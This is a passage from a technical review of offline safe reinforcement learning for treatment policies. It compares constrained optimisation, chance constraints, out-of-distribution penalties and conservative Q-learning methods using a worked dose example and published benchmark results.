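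In the two simplest tasks, CPO held the cost almost exactly at the limit. The theory behind it promises far less. Achiam and colleagues prove that a step can overshoot the limit by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from taking one action under the new policy and then returning to the old one. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the overshoot can be up to 1,400 times $\epsilon$. Suppose a step in the dose example makes a ninth straight raise one percentage point more likely. The OOD cost rises by about 0.009, while the bound permits a rise of about 14, which is more than a ten-decision episode can cost. Wachi and colleagues accordingly list CPO among the methods without a guarantee of safety, either during training or after it.

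CPO's main attraction is that it keeps policies close to the limit throughout training, which matters when training happens on a real robot. Yan and colleagues run it inside their simulator, where a bad intermediate policy harms nobody. The final policy's cost is what matters there, and they can measure it by simulating new episodes. Other optimisers might do as well or better. On a squatting task for a humanoid robot, the method in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) achieved higher reward and fewer violations than CPO. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) pairs an offline learner with an algorithm that handles the constraint, which removes the need for a simulator of the patient, and reports that the pair respects even tight cost budgets.

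### What a limit on the average permits

The cycling multiplier in the dose example suggests a policy that meets the budget exactly. Before each episode, this policy chooses at random between always raising the dose, with a probability of 5.5 percent, and stopping at level 8. Its OOD cost is $0.055 \times 0.91 \approx 0.05$ and its predicted reward is about 8.1, so the optimiser selects it over stopping at level 8 every time. About one patient in 18 then reaches a dose at which the guardian rejects every action.

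Such lotteries are a normal result of constrained problems. In *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, whose approximation Yan and colleagues follow, the policy chooses between two candidate actions in each state by tossing a biased coin. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) relies on the fact that choosing actions at random along the way is equivalent to choosing one fixed policy at random at the start.

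The departures need not fall on patients at random either. An optimiser gains most by using the budget where the predicted reward outside the region is highest, and the model's errors are likely to be largest there. The budget limits how often the policy relies on untested estimates, but not how wrong those estimates can be. If a faulty estimate put the value of always raising at 1,000 instead of 10, the lottery's predicted reward would jump from 8.1 to about 62, and almost all of it would be fictitious.

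*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) documents controllers that use up their permitted failures in this way. In its simplest environment, the standard method minimises a running cost, such as fuel, while keeping the probability of a violation under a limit. The resulting controller deliberately broke the safety constraint in some runs to lower its cost, so safe runs cost 16.38 on average and unsafe runs only 0.96. The overall average of 9.84 implies that about 42 percent of runs were unsafe. The paper's remedy is to optimise only the performance of runs that satisfy the constraint, so that the controller gains nothing from a violation. With that change, unsafe runs cost 6.85, and safe runs cost about the same as before. A guarded problem could apply the same idea by giving no reward for episodes that leave the in-distribution region.

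An alternative to limiting the average cost is to set a limit that every episode must meet. In the dose example, a rejected pair has a cost of at least 0.91 wherever it occurs, so a limit of 0.05 per episode forbids rejected pairs altogether. Wachi and colleagues describe how to enforce such a limit by tracking the remaining budget and dividing it by $\gamma$ after each step to offset the discounting. Starting from 0.05 at $\gamma = 0.99$, the remaining budget is too small to allow even one rejected pair until about 300 decisions have passed.

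Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) object in *PROSH* that strict limits rule out good policies. They give a small problem in which one action is rewarding but costly and the other is safe. Under an average limit of 0.5, the best policy picks each half the time. A shield that blocks unsafe actions would forbid that policy, as would a limit on every episode. Their argument is sound if costs add up across episodes, as with money or wear on a machine. An average is harder to justify in medicine, because a patient who receives an untested dose gets no benefit from the caution shown to other patients.

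Yan and colleagues accept some departures from the training data because a patient may deteriorate in a way that no treatment could have prevented and end up in a state the records hardly cover. If every state has some chance of leading there, no policy is guaranteed to stay within the data, so no policy can satisfy a limit that applies to every episode.

### From an average to a probability

What Yan and colleagues want is a chance constraint, a requirement that the policy stay in-distribution for a set number of steps with high probability:

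$$\Pr\left(\hat g(s_h,a_h) = 0 \;\text{ for all } h \le H\right) > 1-\beta$$

In their conference slides, Yan and colleagues describe the guardian's constraint as a probabilistic limit on trajectories that enter the OOD region. The optimiser does not impose this limit directly, because standard CMDP algorithms need a sum of per-step costs, and the probability of ever entering that region is not such a sum. Sparse signals are also a problem. When Mestres and colleagues tried to train on the chance constraint itself, learning tended to stall, so they switched to a smoothed cost for each step.

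The OOD cost does limit the probability of leaving, and the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose an episode first visits a rejected pair at step $k$, where $k \le H$. That visit alone adds $\gamma^k$ to the episode's discounted count, and $\gamma^k$ is at least $\gamma^H$. Every episode that leaves by step $H$ therefore has a count of at least $\gamma^H$, and every other episode has a count of at least 0. Averaging over episodes gives

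$$\Pr(\text{leave by step } H) \le \frac{V_{\hat g,\hat T}^{\pi}}{\gamma^H}$$

The first decision is step 0, so an episode of 20 decisions ends at $H = 19$. A budget of 0.05 then limits the probability of leaving to 6 percent at $\gamma = 0.99$ and to 37 percent at $\gamma = 0.9$. Mestres and colleagues prove the same relation for unsafe states. They stress that the two kinds of constraint are not equivalent, because a low cost implies a low probability of leaving, but not the reverse.

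*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) treats discounting as equivalent to counting every visit in full in an episode that may end after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, such an episode reaches its twentieth decision only 13.5 percent of the time, so what happens there has little effect on the optimisation, even though a real patient's treatment does not stop early because of discounting.

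How many episodes may leave under a given budget depends on when the departures happen and how long they last. These are the largest shares that a budget of 0.05 permits over 20 decisions:

| Pattern of departure | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves at the first decision and never returns | 0.27% | 0.57% |
| Visits one rejected pair, at the first decision | 5% | 5% |
| Visits one rejected pair, at the last decision | 6.1% | 37% |

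The last row shows that nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the policy. In the first row, however, a policy that stays outside for a long time incurs a cost at every step, so the budget can be many times stricter than the intended probability. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020) criticizes methods that replace a chance constraint with a sum of costs for this reason, and finds in its experiments that they can produce policies much safer than the designer asked for. For a guardian, the extra strictness towards long departures is probably welcome, because the model's errors build up while the policy is outside.

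### Testing Lemma 1

Yan and colleagues claim a simpler link, with no division by $\gamma^H$. In Lemma 1, they state that for any $\beta > 0$ there are a discount factor $\bar\gamma < 1$ and a horizon $\bar H$ such that, whenever $\gamma \ge \bar\gamma$ and $H \le \bar H$, an OOD cost of at most $\beta$ guarantees the chance constraint with the same $\beta$.

The dose lottery is a counterexample. Its OOD cost is 0.05, but it leaves the region in 5.5 percent of episodes, because it leaves only at the tenth decision, where a visit counts for just 0.91. Raising $\gamma$ shrinks the discrepancy but doesn't remove it. For any $\gamma$ below 1 and any $H$ of at least 1, a policy that leaves only at step $H$ can meet a budget of $\beta$ and still leave with probability $\beta/\gamma^H$, provided that this is at most 1. The lemma holds only for $H = 0$, when there is a single decision.

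The proof compares the OOD cost with the undiscounted expected number of visits to rejected pairs up to step $H$. The OOD cost also includes visits after step $H$, but discounting reduces it. The proof relies on the OOD cost being larger at $\gamma = 1$, and therefore also at some values of $\gamma$ just below 1. But at $\gamma = 1$ it is larger only if the policy visits more rejected pairs after step $H$. The dose lottery and the sepsis records are both finite, with at most 20 time steps in a sepsis record, so when $H$ is the last step, no later visits can offset the discounting. Even for policies with later visits, how close $\gamma$ must be to 1 depends on the policy, and the proof does not show that one value below 1 works for all of them.

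Yan and colleagues point to earlier work for the choice of $\gamma$ and the budget, including the survey by Wachi and colleagues, which shares two authors with their paper. The survey's theorem does not have this error, because it covers only undiscounted costs. At $\gamma = 1$, the probability of leaving is at most the expected number of visits, with no correction needed.

The error is small when $\gamma$ is close to 1 and episodes are short. Dividing by $\gamma^H$ corrects it, but the correction grows with the horizon. With a budget of 0.05 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound on the probability of leaving is about 14 percent at $H = 100$ and reaches 100 percent just before $H = 300$, at which point it guarantees nothing.

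### From the simulator to the patient

Everything so far concerns episodes in the learned model. Yan and colleagues extend Lemma 1 to the true dynamics by arguing that a modest $H$ limits how far the model's errors can spread, while a $\gamma$ close to 1 gives later visits enough weight to compensate. They call the argument heuristic and say only that it is "reasonable to expect" the result. Part of their reason is that the model is accurate for pairs within the data. This looks circular, because the argument is supposed to show that the policy stays within the data.

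A more careful version avoids the circularity. Until the first departure, the guardian accepts every pair the policy visits. Suppose that, for each accepted pair, the model's predicted probability of any event at the next state is within $\epsilon$ of the true one. Then a simulated patient and a real one can be matched so that they follow the same path, with at most an $\epsilon$ chance of diverging at each step. The real probability of leaving by step $H$ is therefore at most the simulated probability plus $H\epsilon$. For 20 decisions, a simulated probability of 6 percent and an $\epsilon$ of 1 percent, the bound is 26 percent. Keeping it to 10 percent or less would require an $\epsilon$ of at most 0.2 percent, which would be hard to achieve with a nearest-neighbour model of intensive care. The argument also fails for pairs that the guardian accepts by mistake, where the model's error may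 be large.

The model's predictions are even less reliable after the policy leaves the training data. A nearest-neighbour simulator always finds nearest cases, even when they are far away. After a dose never seen in the data, it may show the patient returning straight to a familiar state, and so count only one step outside the data when the real patient would remain outside for many. This error does not affect the bound on the probability of leaving, which uses only the first departure.

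### Setting the budget

The bound turns a tolerable probability of leaving into a budget. To keep that probability at or below $\beta$ up to step $H$, set

$$\bar c_{\hat g} = \beta\,\gamma^H$$

For a 5 percent probability over 20 decisions, this gives a budget of 0.041 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.0068 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The paper reports neither the budget nor the discount factor used for sepsis, so a reader cannot tell what probability of leaving the training data the constraint allowed.

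A discount factor close to 1 makes the OOD cost closely track the probability of leaving the training data, but it also makes the theoretical limit on CPO's overshoot nearly useless. The factor in that limit is 1,400 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 13 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The OOD cost can instead have its own discount factor, which can be 1 for episodes of fixed length. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that in practice the discount factor for costs is often higher than the one for rewards. They also warn that with two different factors the best policy may have to depend on the past, whereas with a single factor it can depend on the current state alone.

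Comparing a proposed budget with the clinicians' own OOD cost helps show how strict it is. Suppose the guardian rejects 5 percent of recorded pairs, spread evenly over 20 decisions per patient. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the clinicians' OOD cost is about 0.9, or 18 times a budget of 0.05. If the rejections were independent, 64 percent of patients would leave the guardian's accepted region at least once. A policy that meets the budget must therefore be far more conventional than the clinicians it learned from. It can reduce its OOD cost somewhat by preferring common treatments, but it has no control over which patients it treats.

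The budget also needs a margin for sampling error, because the optimiser estimates the OOD cost from a finite number of simulated episodes. If a policy leaves its training data in 5 percent of episodes on average, about one in ten batches of 1,000 episodes will show a rate of 4.1 percent or less. Mestres and colleagues note that a designer can allow for this kind of error by tightening the limit. Achiam and colleagues instead inflate the cost they constrain, adding to each visit's cost the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon. This almost entirely offset CPO's approximation errors, and it smoothed a cost that would otherwise jump between 0 and 1. A guardian's verdict jumps in the same way, so inflating the OOD cost might also help.

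### When no policy meets the budget

Suppose 8 percent of patients arrive in a state so rare that the guardian rejects every treatment for them. Each of these patients has a cost of at least 1 at the first decision, before any discounting. Every policy therefore has an OOD cost of at least 0.08, and none can meet a budget of 0.05.

The optimisers described here give no warning when no permissible policy exists. A multiplier keeps rising, by 0.03 a round in the best case if $\eta = 1$, until the reward hardly matters. When CPO cannot find a permissible step, it takes a recovery step that ignores reward and only lowers the cost, and Mestres and colleagues use a similar fallback. Achiam and colleagues designed the recovery step for a policy that has exceeded the limit through approximation error, so it relies on there being a permissible policy to return to. Without one, training still produces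 a policy, but that policy exceeds the limit and has had little or no chance to learn good treatment.

Limits can also conflict even when each could be met alone. For example, the model may predict that only an unfamiliar dose will keep a certain group's oxygen above 92 percent. CPO's recovery step, as Achiam and colleagues tested it, handles only one constraint, so if there are several, someone has to decide which cost to lower first. Lowering the oxygen cost first would mean trusting the model about a dose for which it has almost no evidence.

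Before maximising any reward, a designer can check whether a budget is achievable by training a policy only to minimise the OOD cost, which gives the smallest budget that any policy can meet. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues learn such a minimum for every state-action pair, as a fallback for their shield. Calculating the minimum for each starting state would also identify the patients whom no policy can keep in-distribution.

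The hospital then has several options, some safer than others. Relaxing the guardian's threshold makes the problem solvable by relabelling thinly covered pairs as familiar, but it adds no evidence about them. Raising the budget to 0.13 leaves the policy its original 0.05 for everyone else, but the policy would then also recommend treatments for the 8 percent based on untested estimates. More records of such patients would help, if they exist. Otherwise the hospital can exclude these patients from the policy and leave their treatment to clinicians, which requires a check at admission as well as a constraint during training.

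## Reward penalties, stopping states and filtered updates

Methods can use a classifier's output for a state-action pair to limit an expected cost. They can also end the simulated episode when the policy reaches an unfamiliar pair, ignore any reward expected from that pair onwards, or subtract a penalty from the reward. These three alternatives leave an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with no constraint to satisfy, but someone has to decide how heavily to penalize leaving the training data.

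### Ending the episode at the edge of the data

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, add an artificial state called HALT to the learned model. They call a pair known if they can guarantee that the model's probabilities for the next state are within a distance $\alpha$ of the true ones, and unknown otherwise. An unknown pair leads straight to HALT, which the policy can never leave:

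$$\hat T_p(\text{HALT} \mid s,a) = 1 \;\text{ if } (s,a) \text{ is unknown or } s = \text{HALT}, \qquad r_p(\text{HALT},a) = -\kappa$$

The learned model and the reward are unchanged everywhere else. Nobody can check the guarantee without knowing the true probabilities, so Kidambi and colleagues train four models in their experiments and treat a pair as unknown if any two models' predictions of the next state differ by more than a threshold.

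MOReL's penalty counts only the first departure, so unlike the OOD cost, it does not depend on the model's unreliable predictions after that point. A first departure at step $T$ gives a penalty of $\kappa\gamma^{T+1}/(1-\gamma)$, or 99 for a departure at the first decision ($T = 0$) with $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

Even a penalty this large does not rule out leaving the training data. Suppose one treatment earns 0.5 at every step, for a total of 50. Another earns 1 at every step, for a total of 100, but carries some risk of immediately putting the patient into a state where every pair is unknown. With $\kappa = 1$, the largest reward available here and the value MOReL's main theorem would use, the optimiser selects the second treatment as long as the risk is below about 25 percent. With $\kappa = 10$, the threshold is about 5 percent.

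Liu and colleagues need neither a model nor an extra state. They apply their density threshold $b$ inside the Q-learning update. Let $\zeta(s,a)$ be 1 if a pair's estimated density is at least $b$ and 0 otherwise. The target then becomes

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} \zeta(s',a')\, Q(s',a')\right]$$

A poorly covered pair therefore contributes a future value of zero, whatever its estimated value. For discrete states, Liu and colleagues suggest setting $b$ to a minimum number of records divided by the dataset size, so that a pair passes the filter only if it has at least that many records.

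Zero is a pessimistic value only if true values are never negative, which Liu and colleagues assume. Many natural rewards violate this assumption. For example, the physiological reward that Tumay and colleagues define for heart pump patients is minus a sum of penalties, so it never exceeds zero before normalisation. With that reward, a filtered pair would look at least as good as the best recorded treatment, and the filter would push the policy out of the data. Adding a constant to every reward fixes this when all episodes have the same length.

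Even with positive rewards, the filter removes only the incentive beyond the edge. In the dose example, the model predicts a reward of 10 for always raising the dose and 8 for stopping at level 8. If 3 of the 10 come from the decision at level 9, the filter reduces the total to 7 and the optimiser stops at level 8. If only 1 comes from that decision, the filtered total is 9 and the optimiser still raises the dose every time. The patient then reaches level 9, where both actions have a filtered value of zero and the policy has no basis for choosing between them.

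Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine a hard stop with a penalty in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They train a network to give each combination of state, action and next state a number called its energy, which is low for transitions like those in the data. To separate these sharply from other transitions, they train the network against false next states that differ only slightly from real ones. During policy training, they search for the next state with the lowest energy. If even that energy exceeds a threshold, they stop the simulation and count future reward as zero, as Liu and colleagues do. Otherwise, they subtract a penalty that grows with how much several models' estimates of the value of what follows differ.

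The threshold has a weak basis in the training method because it compares energies between different state-action pairs, which the training loss never does. The network learns by comparing a real next state with false ones for the same state and action, so adding 5 to every energy for one pair would leave the loss unchanged. Fang and colleagues report that prediction errors on accepted and rejected samples support their detector, so the network may learn energies that are comparable across pairs anyway. On D4RL, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert, their method averages 80.8. MOBILE, an earlier method that relies on a penalty alone, averages 80.0, so the benchmark gives little reason to prefer the combination.

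### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, let the simulated episode continue past unfamiliar pairs but reduce the reward there:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u(s,a)$ is an estimate of the model's error and $\lambda$ is its price. They derive the price from an exact relation between the two environments. A policy's true return equals its return in the model minus $\gamma$ times the discounted sum of the model's errors about the value of the next state. If $u$ is at least as large as the true error in the predicted probabilities, and rewards never exceed $r_{\max}$ in size, then setting

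$$\lambda = \frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

ensures that the penalised return is never higher than the true one. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, the price is 99. A pair with an error of 0.01 then loses 0.99, almost the most that any single step can earn.

That penalty would make most policies look worthless, and nobody has an error estimate with the required guarantee. Yu and colleagues therefore choose $\lambda$ by hand, and advise a larger value if $u$ underestimates the error and a smaller one if it overestimates it. Choosing $\lambda$ well is difficult offline, because the best way to compare values would be to try the resulting policies.

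The argument for a soft penalty is that a policy may do better by briefly leaving the data. Yu and colleagues took records of a simulated robot learning to run and changed the reward so that the robot also had to jump. A policy trained with MOPO scored about 4,017, while the best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward. A strict limit on unfamiliar pairs would probably have ruled out that policy. A failed jump in a simulator harms no one, whereas testing an unfamiliar treatment in a hospital could harm a patient.

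The penalty can also lower performance on a task where the data already contain good behaviour. For a simulated hopping robot, with records from a mixture of expert and weaker policies, copying the recorded actions scored 111.9. The model-based method scored 56.0 without a penalty, and MOPO, which uses one, scored 23.7. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to match an expert whose behaviour is in the dataset.

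Published scores do not show whether a hard stop or a soft penalty works better. Kidambi and colleagues report a D4RL average of 64.4 for MOReL and 36.6 for MOPO, but in a later comparison, Fang and colleagues list MOPO at 70.3 on tasks with the same names. The large gap between the two MOPO scores suggests that tuning, implementation or dataset version matters at least as much as the form of the penalty.

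### Noise, and a penalty based on density

Tumay and colleagues object that uncertainty penalties confuse noise with missing data. How strongly this objection applies to a method depends on how the method calculates $u$. It applies in full to the original MOPO, which uses the largest standard deviation that any of its models predicts for the outcome. It applies less to MOReL, which compares the models' average predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as disagreement between models, which is not how the original MOPO calculates it.

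*Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that Yu and colleagues tried only this noise-based estimate and later researchers tried others in MOPO. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which adapts MOPO for robots, penalises only the uncertainty that comes from limited data.

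CORMPO, the algorithm that Tumay and colleagues propose for heart pumps, keeps MOPO's formula but replaces the uncertainty with a density term:

$$u(s,a) = \tau - \log \hat p(s,a)$$

The threshold $\tau$ is a log density, so a pair with a tenth of the threshold density loses $2.3\lambda$ from its reward, and a pair with a hundredth loses $4.6\lambda$. Noise in the outcome doesn't change either penalty, because the density depends only on how often similar pairs occur.

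To test this, Tumay and colleagues generated 5,000 six-hour episodes from their simulator of heart pump patients and made a second version with random noise added to 80 percent of the transitions. MOPO's reward fell 10.6 percent, from 1.059 to 0.947, when it trained on the noisy version. The reward of the same method without a penalty fell from 1.108 to 1.064, and CORMPO's barely changed, from 1.224 to 1.223. These results are consistent with the objection, but MOPO's drop is about as large as the standard deviation between its five training runs. CORMPO also adds clinical terms to the reward, which Tumay and colleagues credit for part of its advantage, so the test does not isolate the effect of the density term.

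Since the logarithm keeps rising with density, $u$ is negative wherever the density is above the threshold, and the penalty becomes a bonus. A pair with ten times the threshold density gains $2.3\lambda$. Tumay and colleagues present this as encouragement to use the model where it is reliable, but it also favours common treatments over less common ones that the data cover well. If two treatments are both above the threshold and one is ten times as common, the policy will choose the rarer one only if its reward before the bonus is at least $2.3\lambda$ higher per step. A guardian with a budget would treat the two the same way, since both are above the threshold.

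The bonus can also offset the penalty for leaving the training data. Ignoring discounting, one visit to a pair with a hundredth of the threshold density incurs a penalty of $4.6\lambda$, and two visits to pairs with ten times the threshold density cancel it. Their theory doesn't justify this offset, because it assumes that the model's error grows only with the positive part of $u$, and the bonus appears in their performance bounds only as a loss. Setting negative values of $u$ to zero would remove both problems and keep the protection against noise.

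### When a penalty and a budget coincide

At a fixed price, the Lagrangian of the guarded problem is simply a reward penalty of $\lambda$ for each rejected pair. Suppose that $\pi_\lambda$ is the best policy at price $\lambda$ and that its OOD cost is $C$. For any other policy $\pi$ with an OOD cost of at most $C$,

$$V_{\hat r}^{\pi} \;\le\; V_{\hat r}^{\pi_\lambda} - \lambda\left(C - V_{\hat g}^{\pi}\right) \;\le\; V_{\hat r}^{\pi_\lambda}$$

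The first inequality holds because $\pi_\lambda$ is optimal for the penalty weight $\lambda$, and the second because the cost of $\pi$ is at most $C$. So $\pi_\lambda$ is also the best policy under a budget of $C$. The best policy for any fixed penalty weight is therefore also the best policy for some budget, but the designer finds out what that budget is only after training.

Finding the penalty weight that meets a chosen budget is harder. In the dose example, the OOD cost is 0.91 for any weight below about 2.19 and 0 for any weight above it. At the threshold the two policies tie, so the penalized objective gives no reason to prefer the random mix of them that uses exactly a budget of 0.05.

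The difference matters more when the predicted rewards are wrong. Suppose the designer sets the penalty at 5, which comfortably keeps the policy in-distribution if the model predicts 10 for always raising. The table shows how many patients reach level 9 when the model predicts more than 10 for always raising but still predicts 8 for stopping at level 8.

| Predicted reward for always raising | Fixed price of 5 | Budget of 0.05 |
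|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 5.5% |
| 13 | All | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | All | 5.5% |

An error of 3 in the prediction is enough to outweigh the fixed penalty. When the prediction is 1,000, keeping the policy within the data would take a penalty of about 1,086, which the designer cannot know in advance. Under a budget, the optimiser raises the penalty until the policy complies. The first row shows the opposite risk, since the budget lets some patients leave the data even when a moderate penalty would have kept them all within it.

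Rescaling the reward also does not change what a budget allows, provided the budget counts visits. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes a fixed penalty ten times weaker relative to them, but the budget still limits the same discounted number of visits. A limit on total uncertainty, which MOPO's penalty corresponds to, does not fix that number, because one very uncertain step can use up as much of the limit as many slightly uncertain ones.

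One advantage of penalties is that a penalised problem always has a solution, even for patients whose every treatment is unfamiliar. If the error estimate is sound and reward is all that matters, the penalty weight also follows from Yu and colleagues' theory, whereas no similar argument yields a budget. A designer can combine the two approaches by trying several penalty weights, simulating the OOD cost of each resulting policy and keeping one that meets the budget, which amounts to adjusting the Lagrange multiplier by hand.

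The budget itself appeared in the theory of offline learning before anyone built a guardian around it. Liu and colleagues compare their learned policy with the best policy in a set defined by

$$\sum_{s,a} \eta^{\pi}(s,a)\,\bigl(1-\zeta(s,a)\bigr) \le \epsilon_\zeta$$

where $\eta^\pi$ is the discounted share of steps that policy $\pi$ spends at each pair. The left side is the OOD cost multiplied by $1-\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ a budget of 0.05 corresponds to an $\epsilon_\zeta$ of 0.0005. Liu and colleagues describe $\epsilon_\zeta$ as the probability of escaping the data during an episode, which understates what it permits. The policy that always raises reaches a rejected pair in every full episode, but its discounted share is only 0.9 percent.

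Liu and colleagues use this limit to define which policies the learned policy is compared with, not to constrain the learned policy itself. Yu and colleagues use a limit on total model error in the same way, and note that it appears only in their analysis. Yan and colleagues made the limit a constraint that the optimiser must satisfy, but they measure it in the learned model, while Liu and colleagues define it for the real environment.

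### Wrong values from an accurate model

All the model-based methods here assume that the danger comes from errors in the model. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics. Performance should have improved if model error were the only problem. They ran the test on MOBILE, but the result holds for any method whose penalty measures model uncertainty, because all such penalties are zero when the model is perfect. The table gives D4RL scores for three robots, using data collected by a partly trained policy. RAVL is Sims and colleagues' proposed alternative.

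| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |

The collapse on two of the three robots happens because the simulations are short. These methods simulate only a few steps at a time from recorded states, to stop model errors from building up. Some states, which Sims and colleagues call edge-of-reach states, can then appear only at the last step of a simulation. The learner uses the values of these states in its targets but never simulates an action from them, so it never corrects those values.

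Suppose treatment in the dose example could continue past ten decisions, and the learner simulated two decisions from each recorded state. The highest recorded state with a decision is level 9, so a simulation can reach level 11 only at its end. The estimated value of raising at level 10 depends on the value of level 11, which is untested because the learner never simulates a decision from there. The optimiser favours whichever untested values are too high, just as it does with unseen actions when there is no model.

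Sims and colleagues confirmed this explanation in a simple task where a point moves around a plane and the learner has the exact dynamics. They cut the simulations to 10 steps, from the full episode length of 30. Estimated values grew without limit, and the final policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward. The problem disappeared when they inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4 percent of the states in training. On the robot tasks, the simulated rewards stayed below 10, but the estimated values would have required rewards of around 100 million.

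Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier penalties worked largely by accident, because model uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. RAVL trains several value estimates and uses the lowest in each target, which penalises states where the estimates differ. They acknowledge that the benchmark models are already very accurate, and that a task with a poor model may also need a penalty for model error.

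A density guardian does not depend on model uncertainty, so it would still reject pairs even with a perfect model, probably including many edge-of-reach pairs. But an OOD cost or a reward penalty takes effect only when the simulation takes the rejected action, and it never takes any action from an edge-of-reach state. If the learner also estimates future OOD costs by Q-learning, that estimate is just as untested there as the reward. Checking the next pair inside the update, as Liu and colleagues do, closes this gap. Simulating every episode to its real end also closes it, but gives the model's errors more steps to build up.

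## Why penalising unfamiliar actions alone is not enough

A guardian tests a state and an action together. Many popular offline methods test only the action, discouraging choices that are rare in a given state without asking whether the state itself is rare. The frequency of a pair in the data is a product:

$$p(s,a) = p(s)\,\pi_b(a \mid s)$$

Here $p(s)$ is how often the state occurs and $\pi_b(a \mid s)$ is the behaviour policy's probability of taking the action there. An action-only penalty depends on $\pi_b(a \mid s)$ alone, so an action that is common in its state gets the same penalty whether that state has three records or thirty thousand.

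### Lowering the value of rare actions

The best-known method of this kind is conservative Q-learning (CQL). *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes learning values that are lower bounds on the true ones, so that the learner cannot be misled by overestimates. To do this, CQL adds a term to the usual training error. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025), which applies CQL to teams of agents, gives a version that for a single agent reads

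$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\; a \sim \mu}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)$$

where $D$ is the dataset and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Minimising this term lowers the values of actions drawn from $\mu$, which can be a uniform distribution or the learner's own policy, and raises the values of recorded actions.

If the learner stores a separate value for every pair and minimises half the squared error plus this term, each value settles at its usual target minus

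$$\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

The state's frequency $p(s)$ multiplies both parts of the loss, so it cancels. In the dose example, let $\mu$ be a policy that always raises the dose. "Raise" then loses $1.5\alpha$ both at dose level 0, where the hospital has about 9,940 records of it, and at level 9, where the hospital has about one.

A larger $\alpha$ doesn't solve the problem. Ignoring discounting, a policy that always raises the dose loses $15\alpha$ over ten decisions, and one that raises it eight times and then holds loses about $13.3\alpha$. The model predicts rewards of 10 and 8 for them, so stopping at level 8 scores higher only if $\alpha$ is above 1.2. At that strength, a policy that never raises the dose loses about $6.7\alpha$ and beats both if its predicted reward is above zero. A penalty large enough to deter the last raises therefore also deters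 the well-documented early ones.

Yan and colleagues likewise criticise CQL for suppressing unfamiliar actions but not addressing unfamiliar states. Their claim that CQL can imitate clinicians but not improve on them is too strong. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists total scores on 12 sets of simulated robot data of 708.9 for CQL and 472.7 for plain imitation.

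### Restricting the choice to likely actions

Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), by Fujimoto and colleagues, limits which actions the policy can choose. A generative model trained on the records proposes several plausible actions for the current state. A second network may adjust each one slightly, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimated value. BCQ imitates the behaviour policy when there is one proposal and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when both are unlimited.

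Fujimoto and colleagues write that a policy should visit state-action pairs similar to those in the data, and they list reaching familiar states among its aims. But BCQ firmly restricts only actions. For states, it trains two value estimates and gives more weight to the lower one, which penalises states where the two differ.

Kumar and colleagues' method, BEAR, uses a looser rule. The policy must choose among actions that the behaviour policy might take, but need not match how often the behaviour policy takes them, so it may always take an action that clinicians chose one time in twenty. Because the behaviour policy's formula is unknown, BEAR compares samples of the two policies' actions using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance. With few samples, this distance stays about the same if you replace the behaviour policy with a uniform distribution over the same range of actions,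 so limiting the distance roughly restricts the policy to that range.

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) does count records of state-action pairs. According to *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), it improves on a baseline policy where it can guarantee an improvement and falls back on the baseline where uncertainty is too high. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes the main version, which keeps the baseline's probability for every pair with too few records and optimises over the rest. That paper's experiments set the threshold at ten, the same number as in the dose example. SPIBB would therefore copy the clinicians at level 9, but unlike a guardian with a budget, it would not discourage the policy from taking patients there.

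### Unfamiliarity as a safety cost

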